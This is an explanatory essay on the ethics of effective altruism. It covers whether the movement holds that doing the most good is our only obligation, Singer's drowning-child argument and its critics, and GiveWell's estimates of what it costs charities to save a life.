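# Effective altruism and the claim that our only moral obligation is to do the most good

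## Does effective altruism say that our only obligation is to do the most good?

Effective altruism is the project of finding out how to help others as much as possible and acting on the findings, and the movement of people who pursue that project. Many of them give a fixed share of their income to the charities they judge do the most good per dollar. Others choose a career by how much good it would do, or research which of the world's problems deserve attention first. The movement began among students at Oxford. One of their inspirations, according to the philosopher Peter Singer's *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), was his own 1972 argument that anyone who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child should also pay to save distant strangers. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill recounts that he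 and sixteen others involved in a new organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, chose the name "effective altruism" on 3 December 2011.

Effective altruists have settled on four main causes, which *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell, 2023) lists as global health and development, animal welfare (above all in factory farms), global catastrophes such as pandemics or an AI disaster, and the growth of the movement itself. Members rank these differently. In the movement's 2024 survey, which about 1,850 people answered, some 70 per cent gave AI risks a top or near-top rating, and about as many did the same for global health and poverty (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). Most of the money has gone to global health.

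The movement grew steadily until 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of effective altruism, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In 2026 the movement was back in the news over AI. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on it for promoting AI "doom". A White House memo accused its members of preferring "shrimp over families", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The Economist was warmer in October, when a special issue called effective altruism the century's biggest idea. According to *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026), MacAskill had a right of reply in the same issue.

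People often summarize the ethics of effective altruism as the claim that our only moral obligation is to do the most good. Some effective altruists believe something close to this, but most of the movement's philosophers deny that the project commits anyone to it. Explaining exactly what they deny requires a few terms.

### The strong claim and its parts

Suppose that Nadia has $1,000 to spare. Most people would think it good of her to send the money to a malaria charity but not wrong to keep it. Philosophers call such a gift supererogatory, meaning morally good but not required. If she keeps the money for a holiday, she relies on a prerogative, a permission to give her own interests more weight than an impartial count would. If she has promised the money to a friend, she has a special obligation, a duty to a particular person that comes from a relationship, a promise or a role. She also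 may not steal a neighbour's $1,000 for the malaria charity, even if the neighbour would hardly miss it. This is a constraint, a limit that holds even when breaking it would produce more good. Some philosophers think that Nadia need not give to charity, but that if she does, she must pick the charity that does more good. This would be a conditional obligation, a duty that applies only to someone who has chosen to do something optional.

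Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, regardless of who has them or how close that individual is to the agent. Partiality means giving extra weight to particular people, such as one's family and friends, or to one's own projects.

The strong claim is the view that the one moral obligation anyone has is to do whatever produces the most good, counted impartially. It combines four ideas that a person can accept or reject separately:

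- Maximisation: the thing to aim at is the most good available, and not merely some good or enough.
- Impartiality: the good of a stranger counts for as much as the equal good of a friend.
- Obligation: doing the most good is a duty, so that doing less is wrong.
- Exclusivity: nobody has any other basic duty.

Act consequentialism, the moral theory that an act is right only if no available alternative would have better consequences, contains most of this. Write V(a) for the value of everything that would follow from act a. The theory is then:

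*Act a is right if and only if V(a) ≥ V(b) for every available act b.*

Suppose Nadia can take the holiday, with a value of 2, give the money to her friend as promised, with a value of 5, or give it to the malaria charity, with a value of 40. On the formula, giving to the charity is right and the other two acts are wrong. The formula is maximising because it compares an act with *every* available b, so even an act worth 39 would be wrong. The words "only if" create the obligation. They make any act that falls short of the best wrong, so Nadia must do the best act, or may choose freely among the best if several tie. The word "if" makes the obligation exclusive. An act with the highest V is right whatever else is true of it, so the promise to the friend matters only through its effects, such as the friend's hardship and the loss of trust, which the 5 and the 40 already include. Constraints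 and prerogatives disappear for the same reason. No act can be supererogatory either, because duty already requires the best.

Impartiality is missing from the formula. If V measured only Nadia's own wellbeing, the formula would turn into egoism. Utilitarianism fills the gap by taking the good to be the sum of everyone's wellbeing:

*V(a) = w₁(a) + w₂(a) + … + wₙ(a),*

where wᵢ(a) is the wellbeing of person i if the agent does a. In an encyclopedia entry, Pummer and MacAskill (2019), in *Effective Altruism*, illustrate the impartial part with three people. In one outcome Anya has 1 unit of wellbeing, Basilio 10 and Chloe 100. In another Chloe has 1, Anya 10 and Basilio 100. From an impartial point of view the two outcomes are equally good, and nobody needs to know anything more about the three people to see it.

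Adding up wellbeing is only one way to be impartial. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, might add up the square roots of people's wellbeing. An extra unit for Anya in the first outcome would add about 0.41 to the total, while the same unit for Basilio would add about 0.15. Swapping the names would still leave the total unchanged. The strong claim is therefore act consequentialism with an impartial V, and utilitarianism is its best-known version.

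### How effective altruists define their project

Among the movement's well-known figures, Singer comes closest to the strong claim. *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015) is based on what he calls a very simple idea, that "we should do the most good we can". MacAskill compares five published accounts of effective altruism and notes that only Singer's makes it a normative claim, meaning a claim about what people ought to do.

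But Singer goes on to write that a minimally acceptable ethical life involves using a substantial part of one's spare resources to make the world better, while a "fully ethical life" involves doing the most good one can. These seem to be two thresholds, so someone who meets only the lower one lives acceptably, if not ideally. The strong claim rules this out, because it makes every act short of the best wrong. Singer also does not say in these lines that people have no other duties. As a utilitarian, Singer may believe they have none, but that conclusion depends on utilitarianism. In the 2026 essay, Singer describes the movement as focused on the question of how to do the most good possible with the resources we have, which is close to MacAskill's way of putting it.

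MacAskill defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good "with a given unit of resources", and then using the findings to try to improve the world. MacAskill calls this definition "tentatively impartial and welfarist". "Welfarist" means that the good consists in wellbeing, so art and biodiversity count for what they do for people and animals. "Tentatively" means that this is a working assumption, which MacAskill would revise if effective altruists came to think that the best way to do good might well involve promoting other kinds of value.

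MacAskill defines effective altruism in terms of maximising the good "with a given unit of resources". This concerns how well a person uses the money and time she has set aside for doing good, not how much she sets aside. If Nadia gives $50 a year to the best charity she can find and spends everything else on herself, she maximises in MacAskill's sense, but on the strong claim that our only obligation is to do the most good, she does wrong almost every day of the year.

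MacAskill deliberately left obligation out of his definition of effective altruism, for several reasons. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent were against including any required sacrifice in the definition and 12.5 per cent were for it. Asked whether the definition should be normative at all, 70 per cent said no and 20 per cent said yes. People with very different moral views can also accept a definition without duties, since most plausible views allow that there is some reason to promote wellbeing. Finally, staff at Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income for life, had found that presenting the pledge as an opportunity persuaded more people than presenting it as an obligation.

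MacAskill compares defining the term to engineering rather than science: the aim was a concept that fits the movement's practice and does good if many people take it up. That is a sensible way to design a concept, but it means that the definition's omission of duties is little evidence of whether people have them, or whether effective altruists think they do. Two years earlier, in an introduction to a journal issue on the subject, MacAskill (2017), in *Effective Altruism*, had explicitly denied that being an effective altruist requires believing in a duty always to maximise the good with no room for personal projects, or in a permission to break constraints for the greater good.

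Pummer and MacAskill include constraints in their definition of effective altruism because of an objection they consider: always trying to promote the most good might involve harming people, stealing, lying, or neglecting friends and family. They first reply that this is a reason against *always* pursuing the project, not against pursuing it in some parts of life. They find this reply unsatisfactory because it leaves open the possibility that a perfect effective altruist, who pursued the project all the time, would steal and lie whenever doing so would do the most good. They therefore add a clause to their definition, so that an effective altruist looks for the way to do the most good, and acts on what she finds, "without violating constraints".

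A utilitarian can also accept this wording by holding that there are no constraints to violate. But Pummer and MacAskill clearly think there may be some, and they include duties to put friends and family ahead of strangers among the obligations that can limit the pursuit of the good. Their definition therefore doesn't include the claim that our only obligation is to do the most good, and anyone who believes in constraints has to reject that claim.

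Chappell, a philosopher with utilitarian sympathies, gives a normative account of the philosophy underlying effective altruism. Chappell calls it "beneficentrism", the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and ought to be among one's central life projects. Chappell also describes it as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". Utilitarians hold that beneficentrism covers the whole of fundamental morality, but others can combine it with virtues, prerogatives and further duties. It is more demanding than MacAskill's project, since it implies that a person who never thinks about the general welfare is missing something that ought to be central to her life. But it is still much less demanding than the claim that our only obligation is to do the most good, since one central project leaves room for others.

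Chappell claims that taking part is morally better than not taking part, but not that it is obligatory. The recommendation resembles advice about supererogatory acts, which go beyond duty. One such act may be better than the others, and a sensible person will choose it, though nobody would have standing to blame her for choosing another. Scalar consequentialists apply the same view to all of morality. They rank acts from better to worse but set no point at which an act becomes wrong. So even a convinced consequentialist can reject the strong claim by denying that doing less than the best is forbidden.

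Many effective altruists decline to talk of duty, yet they talk a lot about what people ought to do. Timmerman explains this well in *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem*. Someone who takes up veganism as a worthwhile but optional project ought, given that project, not to eat animal products. In the same sense, a person who has adopted effective altruism as a project ought to do the most good she can, because that is what it means to succeed at it. Whether she was obliged to adopt the project is a separate question. Timmerman recognises that other effective altruists do hold the normative thesis and believe they are morally obliged to do the most good they can.

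### What members believe

It is harder to say how many people are on each side. A 2017 survey of 1,843 members of the movement included a question about whether they saw effective altruism more as an "opportunity" or an "obligation". According to MacAskill, 56.5 per cent of respondents chose answers that referred to a duty or an obligation, and 37.7 per cent chose "opportunity".

A good part of the 2017 majority for duty probably consists of people who would have answered "both" if the form had offered that option. In 2015, when it was available, 42 per cent chose "both", 34 per cent chose opportunity and only 21 per cent chose obligation. The sample was also self-selected, and MacAskill treats the figures as suggestive only.

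The question does not separate the claim that our only obligation is to do the most good from much milder views. A Christian who believes she has a duty to give away a tenth of her income, and spends it on mosquito nets, can honestly answer "obligation", and so can a utilitarian who thinks we owe every spare hour to others.

Most effective altruists surveyed about moral theory have leaned towards consequentialism. In 2017, 52.8 per cent leaned towards utilitarianism and another 12.6 per cent towards other forms of consequentialism. Virtue ethics drew 5.2 per cent and deontology, which holds that duties and constraints matter in themselves, drew 3.9 per cent. The other 25.5 per cent had no opinion or did not know the terms. In 2015, 56 per cent had picked utilitarian consequentialism, according to *EA Survey 2017 Series Community Demographics*. In Rethink Charity's 2019 survey, the consequentialist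 share was 80.7 per cent.

That rise may not be real. Respondents in 2019 chose from a list of four moral theories. Excluding the undecided, about 88 per cent of those who named a theory in 2017 were already consequentialists.

So critics are right that the movement leans heavily consequentialist, but it is less clear how many of its members accept everything in the formula. People who "lean towards" utilitarianism may accept only the scalar version, or may think they have some duties that the theory leaves out. Some respondents also had only a loose understanding of the term. MacAskill met one who took it to cover any theory that a utility function can represent. Ballan's more recent data show that agreement with the movement's characteristic ideas has changed little since 2022, but those ideas concern topics such as the importance of the far future, risk-taking and whether insects can feel,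 not how much people are morally obliged to do.

### Whether the definition understates the practice

Several critics regard the official definition as a kind of retreat. Lim's *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity* sets out an argument in which the political philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes a thin version of effective altruism from a thick one. The thin version holds that individuals should do the most good, on the basis of good evidence, and leaves open what counts as good. (The "should" already goes beyond MacAskill's definition.) On the thick version, effective altruists also adopt a broadly consequentialist morality, rank states of affairs by the suffering and death in them, and rely on tools such as cost-effectiveness analysis and randomised trials. Gabriel concedes that some effective altruists hold only the thin version, but he directs his criticism at the thick one because its commitments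 explain many of the movement's judgements and much of what is distinctive about it. Alice Crary, writing with Lori Gruen and Carol J. Adams, also places the movement inside a "utilitarian frame", as part of a wider case against the idea of maximising good.

John Halstead and several colleagues replied to Gabriel that the definition of effective altruism differs from the present community's recommendations, and that arguments against the community's narrower views are not necessarily arguments against the idea. Chappell goes further, arguing that critics tend not to know how much effective altruists disagree with one another, and that what matters to someone deciding how to live is whether *some* version of the project is worth pursuing.

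The reply is a good one for that person, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to know what the movement's practice assumes. MacAskill concedes a fair amount to the critics on this point. The leading research organisations all count each individual's interests equally. MacAskill thinks it unlikely that members would work to correct an injustice if they believed another action would do more good overall. The definition also excludes views on which the wellbeing of one's compatriots counts for more than that of foreigners.

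Lim finds a similar limit in the reply to Gabriel by Halstead and colleagues, who want effective altruists to support charities only insofar as these produce the most good, impartially conceived, and never for reasons that depend on the giver's own ties and commitments. Many moral views allow such reasons, so the requirement is not neutral between moral views. Singer's advice that people passionate about the arts should give instead to charities that save or improve more lives isn't neutral either. An arts donor who thinks beauty is valuable in itself may disagree with Singer about what is good without having made any mistake about the evidence.

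Gabriel and Lim are persuasive about maximisation and impartiality. Effective altruists assume both when they decide where altruistic money and time should go, and these are still assumptions, though the word "tentatively" makes them easier to revise. But ranking charities by lives saved per dollar doesn't determine how many dollars a person owes, or whether she may break a promise to get the money. Evidence for obligation and exclusivity has to come from elsewhere, and most of it is against them. The philosophers who define the project leave both out, and MacAskill reports a strong norm in the community against reasoning that the end justifies the means.

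The people who accept the strong claim in full are therefore act consequentialists who count everyone impartially and treat anything short of the best as wrong. Some effective altruists are among them, and the survey answers on moral theory suggest that the number is not small. Singer is the most prominent person close to this view, though his 2015 wording allows for a life that is acceptable without being the best. Chappell finds it very appealing to think that helping people more is always morally better, but doesn't make it a duty. The claims that most effective altruists share are weaker. Pummer and MacAskill state a version that fits almost any moral theory. They say that everyone has some reason to help others, whoever they are, and that this reason grows with the size of the benefit. It is therefore strongest for the act that would help most, if other things are equal and nothing outweighs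 it. Many effective altruists add that we have a duty to do a serious amount of this, but they disagree about how much.

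## Does the drowning child show that affluent people must give?

Many effective altruists think that people with money to spare have a duty to give away a substantial amount of it. Singer wrote the best-known argument for this in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) put the cost of keeping them alive for a year at £464 million, of which the world had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the cost of developing the Concorde airliner had already passed £275 million. Singer concluded that governments and almost all well-off individuals were failing the refugees.

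According to Neri's hostile 2026 review, *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, Edmonds's book, a 2025 history of the argument, traces it to the anti-war movement of the 1960s, when Singer was unimpressed by what a teacher's moral philosophy offered on the wars in Korea and Indochina. Singer's essay later inspired Toby Ord and MacAskill to start their pledge organisation, according to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, and 11,083 people have now signed up. Most philosophers reject the conclusion, according to Timmerman's *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), and many do so simply because it asks so much, without saying which premise they think is false.

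### Singer's two principles

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they lack food, shelter or medical care.
2. If a person can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything "of comparable moral importance", she ought to do it.
3. By giving to relief agencies, affluent people can prevent such suffering and death without a sacrifice of that size.
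4. So affluent people ought to give.

Singer takes the first premise for granted and treats the third as a matter of fact, so his argument depends mostly on the second. He counts a sacrifice as comparably important if it involves causing something comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. He uses "obligation" simply as the noun for "ought", and he accepts that his argument makes giving to famine relief required rather than supererogatory. On his view, someone who buys new clothes to look well dressed, when the old ones are warm enough, does wrong by not giving the money away.

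Singer also offers a more moderate principle, which he thinks is enough for his argument. A person ought to prevent something *very* bad if she can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He illustrates this with a child drowning in a shallow pond. The child's death would be very bad, and wading in would muddy the rescuer's clothes, which is morally insignificant.

The two principles can require very different amounts from the same donor. Suppose Nadia takes home $50,000 a year. She spends $25,000 on plain food, rent and the costs of keeping her job, and $15,000 on a nicer flat and savings. Another $6,000 goes on cello lessons and visits to old friends, and $4,000 on clothes and gadgets she would hardly miss. On the moderate principle she must give away the $4,000. Whether she must also give up the cello, the visits and the nicer flat depends on whether they are morally significant,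 and most people would say that at least some of them are. On the strong principle she must give away all $25,000 that doesn't go on basics, since nothing it provides matters as much as a life. She must then cut into the $25,000 for basics until giving more would cause her as much suffering as it relieved. Singer accepts that this would leave a donor in material circumstances very near those of a refugee.

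Nadia may still keep the suit she needs for work, and she shouldn't wear herself out so badly that she ends up helping less. Similarly, a country that gave away 40 per cent of its national product might shrink its economy so much that it would have given more in total at 25 per cent. Singer thinks the strong principle is correct and sees no good reason to prefer the moderate one. But he also thinks that the moderate principle, taken seriously, would slow down the consumer society and perhaps end it.

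### Distance and the other people at the pond

Neither principle depends on how far away the victim is. Singer spends little time defending this. People may be more likely to help someone nearby, and they were once better able to, because they could see what a neighbour needed and could not reach India. But by 1971 relief organisations with staff on the spot had removed most of that advantage. Some philosophers, including Frances Kamm, think that nearness matters in itself, but Timmerman and many other critics grant Singer the point.

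The child in the pond and the refugee in Bengal are both strangers to the rescuer. Comparing them could show that distance is morally irrelevant, but not that relationships are. If Nadia's brother lives in Bengal and a stranger lives next door, most people would say that she owes more to her brother, even though he lives farther away.

Singer gives more attention to the objection that a donor is only one of millions who could help. He replies that the drowning child's claim on each person at the pond is just as strong when several others are standing around doing nothing. He then considers a subtler version, on which Nadia need give only £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in her position gave that much, and she has no reason to give more than the others. But this shows only that she would owe £5 if everyone else gave £5 too. Since they won't, a larger gift will prevent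 suffering that a £5 gift would leave.

If everyone accepted Singer's argument and gave to the point of hardship, relief funds would have far more than they could use, which seems absurd. Singer answers that how much a person owes depends partly on what others give or will predictably give, so the duty shrinks once the money is coming in. People would give too much only if they were mistaken about what others were doing.

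### Unger's envelope and the vintage car

The philosopher Peter Unger agrees with Singer's conclusion but thinks the argument has reached a stand-off, because people who feel sure they may ignore a charity appeal will just reject the general principle. So in *Living High and Letting Die*, Unger (1996) uses pairs of cases to challenge that feeling.

In the Envelope, you receive an appeal from UNICEF and correctly believe that a $100 cheque would save more than thirty children, but you throw the appeal away. In the Vintage Sedan, you have lovingly restored an old Mercedes, your one luxury. On a country road you meet a man who cut his leg badly on barbed wire while trespassing to watch birds. He will lose the leg unless you drive him to a hospital fifty miles away, but his blood would ruin the leather seats, and repairing the damage would cost over $5,000. You drive off and he loses the leg.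 Almost everyone says that throwing away the appeal isn't even mildly wrong but that leaving the man is seriously wrong.

Unger then lists the ways the first act looks worse. Helping would have cost a fiftieth as much, and over thirty people lost their lives, whereas in the second case one person lost a limb. The man was an educated adult, largely responsible for his predicament, and he got into it by trespassing, while the children had done nothing to cause theirs. Anyone who wants to keep both verdicts needs to find a difference between the cases that outweighs all of this.

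Unger's price of about $3 a life is far too low by today's estimates, which run to thousands of dollars even for the best charities. The higher price does less to excuse not giving than one might expect, because in Unger's car case the owner has to spend over $5,000 to save a stranger's leg.

Unger argues that we should trust our harsh reaction to the car over our lenient reaction to the envelope because people tend to excuse a wrong while it is still normal. Most Americans think of George Washington as a good man, although he kept slaves until he died. Yet readers condemn an imaginary present-day Australian whose slaves live in great comfort and who gives almost all of a large income to save poor children. Throwing away charity appeals is normal. In 1993 the American committee for UNICEF wrote to over four million people with a good record of giving, and just under 1 per cent of the recipients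 of each mailing sent anything.

The slavery example shows that custom can distort moral judgement, but not that custom explains why we excuse people who don't donate. A sceptic could also try to explain away our judgement of the driver, since it is hard to think calmly about a bleeding man calling for help. Unger concedes that logic alone would let someone remove the inconsistency by excusing both the driver and people who don't donate, though he finds that answer repellent. His last chapter offers a theory of moral language on which it is "perfectly correct", in ordinary conversation, to say that people have no obligations to distant children. Feldman (1998), in *Review of Peter Unger, Living High and Letting Die*, argues that this conflicts with the rest of the book, and that no way of avoiding the conflict works.

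Unger concludes that well-off readers should give away most of what they own and will earn. Martha Nussbaum, reviewing *Living High and Letting Die* for the London Review of Books in 1997, imagined everyone doing so. Universities and research centres would close, governments would lose their tax base, and an unelected Oxfam would run much of the world. Unger replied in a letter that his advice was for a reader in the world as it is, where Oxfam America, CARE and the American committee for UNICEF together received less in private donations than Harvard. Nussbaum's objection is the £5 argument in reverse, and the same answer applies, because what Nadia owes depends on what other people are actually doing.

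Nussbaum's other complaint is harder to answer. Thoughtful people often decide in advance how much to give and to whom, and then throw away any appeals that come in the post. If Nadia gives a tenth of her income every January, throwing away an envelope in March seems quite different from driving past a bleeding man, because she can't budget in January for a stranger she will meet on the road. People may judge the Envelope case leniently partly because they assume that those who throw the envelope away do their share in other ways, which is false of the many who give nothing.

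### How much is poverty like a pond?

The rescuer at the pond can see the child and knows that wading in will work. A donor relies on a chain of other people, and some charities achieve nothing. Singer has adjusted his third premise to allow for this, and the 2019 version refers to *effective* aid agencies, as Luczak (2025) points out in *Rethinking Singer*.

Uncertainty alone doesn't remove the duty to give. If saving a life costs $5,000 on average, a $100 gift amounts to a one-in-fifty chance of saving a child. Most people would probably still say, though less confidently, that it is wrong to walk past a drowning child when ruining a $100 coat would give a one-in-fifty chance of saving her. The risk of doing harm is a more serious problem. Nussbaum warns that direct giving will probably make matters worse if it undermines economic planning and markets in poor countries. Where that is true,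 the third premise fails for that kind of gift, and the donor has to look for a better way to give.

A rescue also ends once the child is out of the water, while poverty continues and has causes. Neri asks why so many children are in the water in the first place, and which charity the abolitionists should have donated to. Some evidence in Unger's own book also suggests that the causes matter. The Indian state of Kerala was poorer than India as a whole, yet its people lived longer than those of any other state. Unger attributes this mostly to secure food, safe water and basic health care under a responsive democratic government. Nussbaum cites the economist Amartya Sen's finding that free speech and a free press help to prevent famines.

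These are good reasons to think that politics may save more lives than donations do, but much weaker reasons for doing nothing. If a child drowns in the same pond every week because it has no fence, a passer-by who learns this should pull out today's child and then campaign for a fence. Singer did not object to people who thought campaigning more important than giving, but he criticized those who called relief the government's responsibility and then neither gave nor pressed the government to act.

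### Unlucky Lisa

Timmerman grants Singer that distance is irrelevant, that other people's inaction is no excuse, and that people can have duties to help those they never harmed. But he disputes that the reaction to one drowning child supports the second premise. When people imagine the pond, they assume that the emergency is very unusual. They imagine that they haven't been sacrificing clothes to save children every day, and they don't expect to start.

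Timmerman removes that assumption with the case of Lisa. Hackers have broken into her bank account and are taking $200 every five minutes until she appears at the bank in person. On the way, she must pass hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a drowning child whom she could rescue in five minutes. Nobody else is there to help, and the remaining children all drown as soon as she enters the bank. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

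According to the second premise, which Timmerman quotes from Singer's 2009 book *The Life You Can Save*, it is wrong not to prevent something bad when one can do so without sacrificing anything "nearly as important". Lisa would therefore have to go on rescuing until she had lost her house, car, books and art, keeping only what she needed to stay healthy. She could never rebuild her life, because she would have to spend each day's earnings on more rescues. Timmerman finds it intuitive that it is permissible for her, at least once in the next eighty years, to reach the bank in time to afford an evening at the theatre, and if it is, the premise is false.

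Some people will deny that Lisa may go, or say that reactions to such odd cases are worthless as evidence. Timmerman answers that the pond is an odd case too. If reactions to odd cases count as evidence, Lisa's case casts doubt on the premise, and if they don't, the pond gives the premise no support.

Singer's best reply is to defend his principle without relying on the pond. His 1972 essay presents the pond as an application of a principle he had already called almost uncontroversial. Timmerman notes that Singer distrusts intuitions about particular acts but not about abstract principles, so Singer's confidence presumably comes from the principle itself. This reply is consistent, but it gives up much of what made the argument famous. Singer wanted to show ordinary readers that they were already committed to giving, and a reader who found the principle obvious may find it less so after seeing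 what it would require of Lisa.

A defender can also describe the evening in terms of the children who drown. If the theatre costs $200, Lisa has to stop five minutes sooner, and one more child drowns. If she goes once a year for eighty years, eighty children drown, which makes it less clear that she is permitted to go. Yet if she has otherwise saved one child a day, she will have saved more than 29,000, and it would be strange to consider the eighty deaths without also considering those rescues.

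Much depends on whether Lisa's sacrifices are counted separately or together. No single $200 loss matters as much as a child's life, so if each is counted separately, she must keep saving children indefinitely. Together, though, her losses amount to nearly everything that made her life worth living, and arguably she has at some point done enough. But counting the losses together doesn't refute Singer's moderate principle. A life without any further pleasure is surely a morally significant sacrifice, so that principle would let her go to the theatre, and Timmerman's case refutes only the stronger wording.

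The case doesn't make giving optional either. Timmerman is inclined to think that Lisa must rescue a great many children, and that people in rich countries must give aid agencies as much as they would have to give up in her position. For someone like Nadia, who now gives nothing, that could be a great deal of money. His reply has become standard. It has its own chapter in the textbook *Exploring Ethics*, which Oxford University Press's *Chapter 23 Chapter Summary* outlines for students.

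### Could there be no duty at all?

Davis (2023) defends the answer that Unger found repellent, arguing in *The Moral Status of Beneficence* that people have no duty to aid strangers, distant or nearby, unless they have voluntarily taken one on. On this view, which Davis calls "rights minimalism", people have rights against interference but no claim on anyone's help.

The view allows that strangers' interests matter enormously. It distinguishes a reason's *justifying* strength, which can make an act permissible or sensible despite the sacrifice involved, from its *requiring* strength, which can make it wrong to do anything else. A wonderful holiday can justify spending a year's savings without requiring anybody to go. Davis thinks other people's need is similar but far weightier. It could justify Nadia giving up her flat and her pension, but it never makes it wrong for her to keep them. On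 this view, effective altruists who give a lot are moral heroes, because they do something admirable that nobody could demand of them.

Davis draws on an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which Thomson is dying and only the touch of the actor Henry Fonda's cool hand can save her. She has no right to have him fly across the country to do so. If he is in the same room, refusing would be indecent, but Thomson thinks she still has no right to his touch, because rights don't depend on how easy it is to help. On Davis's reading, he isn't morally *required* to cross the room either.

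Most philosophers prefer a middle position, a duty to give that leaves room for a life of one's own. Davis thinks they reach it by relying on untrustworthy intuitions. Self-interest makes people think they owe little, the wish to look good makes them say they owe a lot, and political loyalties bias them in both directions. Setting these intuitions aside leaves two views, a very demanding one and the minimalist one. Davis favours the minimalist view because it fully respects the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's life isn't a resource for others.

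This position is coherent, and few people notice how close it is to the way they live. But Davis's main argument supports it only weakly. If self-interest and politics distort judgements about aid, it is hard to see why they wouldn't also distort judgements about the separateness of persons. Davis admits that the two surviving views look roughly symmetrical at first, and says that if there is any duty to strangers, a demanding one is the most likely. This gives a reader who is sure that the passer-by must pull out the child a reason to move towards Singer's view.

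The minimal view also applies less well to giving money than to rescue. Its rationale is that nobody may make demands on another person's body, and a bank transfer hardly uses Nadia's body. Davis deliberately makes no claim about property or whether states should redistribute wealth. So rights minimalism leaves open whether a government may rightly tax Nadia to buy the mosquito nets that she has no duty to buy herself.

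### From saving a child to doing the most good

If rescuing the child is a duty, much of Singer's argument survives the disanalogies. Affluent people ought to prevent serious harm when they can do so at a modest sacrifice, and for most of them this means doing much more than they do now. The stronger claim, that doing the most good is our only duty, requires several further steps.

Luczak argues that Singer's premises don't imply his conclusion that people who don't donate to aid agencies do wrong, although even critics such as Timmerman call the argument valid. People can also prevent suffering by volunteering, giving blood or bone marrow, starting a charity or campaigning for better trade policy. To get from the premises to donations, Luczak adds the premise that people ought to aid in the most effective way, which is hardly common sense. He imagines someone who thinks that poverty results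 from injustice and works for political reform, even though an equal donation would relieve more suffering. The added premise would make her work wrong, which Luczak thinks is too much to ask of someone who is already doing real good.

Singer has a partial answer. If his principle covers *every* bad thing that a person can prevent with a small enough sacrifice, the campaigner isn't finished when she has done some good, because a donation might prevent another death. But her time and money are limited, so she has to choose which harms to prevent. Suppose that Nadia's $4,000 could save one child through one charity or three through another, and she picks the first. To save the three, she would have had to let the one die, and a child's death is morally significant, so the moderate principle doesn't require her to switch. The strong principle requires it only if one death is not "of comparable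 moral importance" to three. Singer evidently reads it that way, since he concludes that people ought to prevent as much suffering as they can. But someone may be certain that she should ruin her clothes to save a drowning child and still have no settled view on whether she must save three children rather than one.

Even then, the duty would be only to prevent as much *harm* as possible. Singer says that his principle requires people to prevent what is bad and "not to promote what is good". He allows that making others as happy as possible might be good but optional. The strong claim could require Nadia to make people who are already comfortable happier, if the gain were large enough, and the pond example doesn't support such a duty.

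The drowning child gives even less support to the claim that doing the most good is our only obligation. Both of Singer's principles have the form "if a person can prevent this harm at this cost, she ought to", which leaves room for any number of other duties. Singer also counts doing "something that is wrong in itself" as a sacrifice of comparable importance, so someone who thinks theft is wrong in itself can accept the strong principle and still refuse to rob a neighbour for famine relief. Unger goes further and holds that lying, cheating and stealing are morally good when they are needed to lessen serious suffering and nobody suffers seriously as a result, but he argues for this separately, with other cases. And although he asks comfortable people to give up most of what they own, he thinks a parent must first do a great deal for her own dependent children.

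## If you give, must you give where it does the most good?

Nadia, from the discussion of Singer's pond argument, has $4,000 to spare and could save one child through one charity or three through another. The moderate version of Singer's principle does not require her to choose the better charity. Many effective altruists think that if she gives, she must choose it, even if she was free to keep the money. This claim matters in practice only if charities differ widely in how much good they do and someone can find out which ones do more.

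### How to compare charities

Effective altruists rely heavily on GiveWell, an American non-profit that looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar. GiveWell (2019), in a tally that it last revised in October 2026, reports that it has directed more than $3.5 billion to the programmes it recommends. Its researchers distinguish a charity's outputs, such as nets delivered, from its outcomes, such as deaths prevented. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives both for the four programmes that it recommends most strongly, with average costs per life for 2022 to 2024:

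| Programme | Cost of the output | Cost of saving a life |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $7 to protect a child | $4,000 |
| Mosquito nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $146 per infant | $4,500 |

Vaccinating an infant costs about 24 times as much as providing a net. Yet the vaccination programme, which pays carers in northern Nigeria to bring babies to a clinic, saves a life for $1,000 less. On these figures, GiveWell expects to save one life for about every 30 infants vaccinated or every 900 nets provided. Charities have often advertised the cost of what they provide as though it were the cost of saving a life. GiveWell (2017) quotes an example from Singer's *The Life You Can Save* of a campaign that told donors $100 spent on ten nets had saved ten lives.

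Most children who sleep under a net would have survived without one. An estimate of counterfactual impact, the difference an act makes compared with what would have happened without it, has to leave those children out. GiveWell (2024) shows how this works for a $6.4 million grant to Malaria Consortium, a charity that gives young children in Nigeria preventive medicine during the malaria season. It follows $3,000 of the money:

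1. Delivering a monthly course of medicine costs about $1.37, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses.
2. A child needs 4.4 courses on average to get through the season, so the money protects 498 children.
3. Without the medicine, about 4.1 children in the area would die of malaria in a year. This includes some older children, who don't take the medicine but benefit because there is less malaria to catch.
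4. About 70 per cent of malaria deaths happen during the season, which leaves 2.9 deaths that the medicine could prevent.
5. The medicine prevents about 46 per cent of those, or 1.3 deaths.
6. Other funders react to the gift by moving some of their own money elsewhere. Allowing for this reduces the total to 1.0.

Saving a life costs $3,000 here, although protecting a child costs only about $6. The calculation is 4.1 × 0.70 × 0.46 × 0.76 ≈ 1.0, where 0.76 is the share of the benefit that remains after other funders have reacted. An error in any of these numbers carries through to the answer. If malaria killed half as many children in the area, saving a life would cost $6,000.

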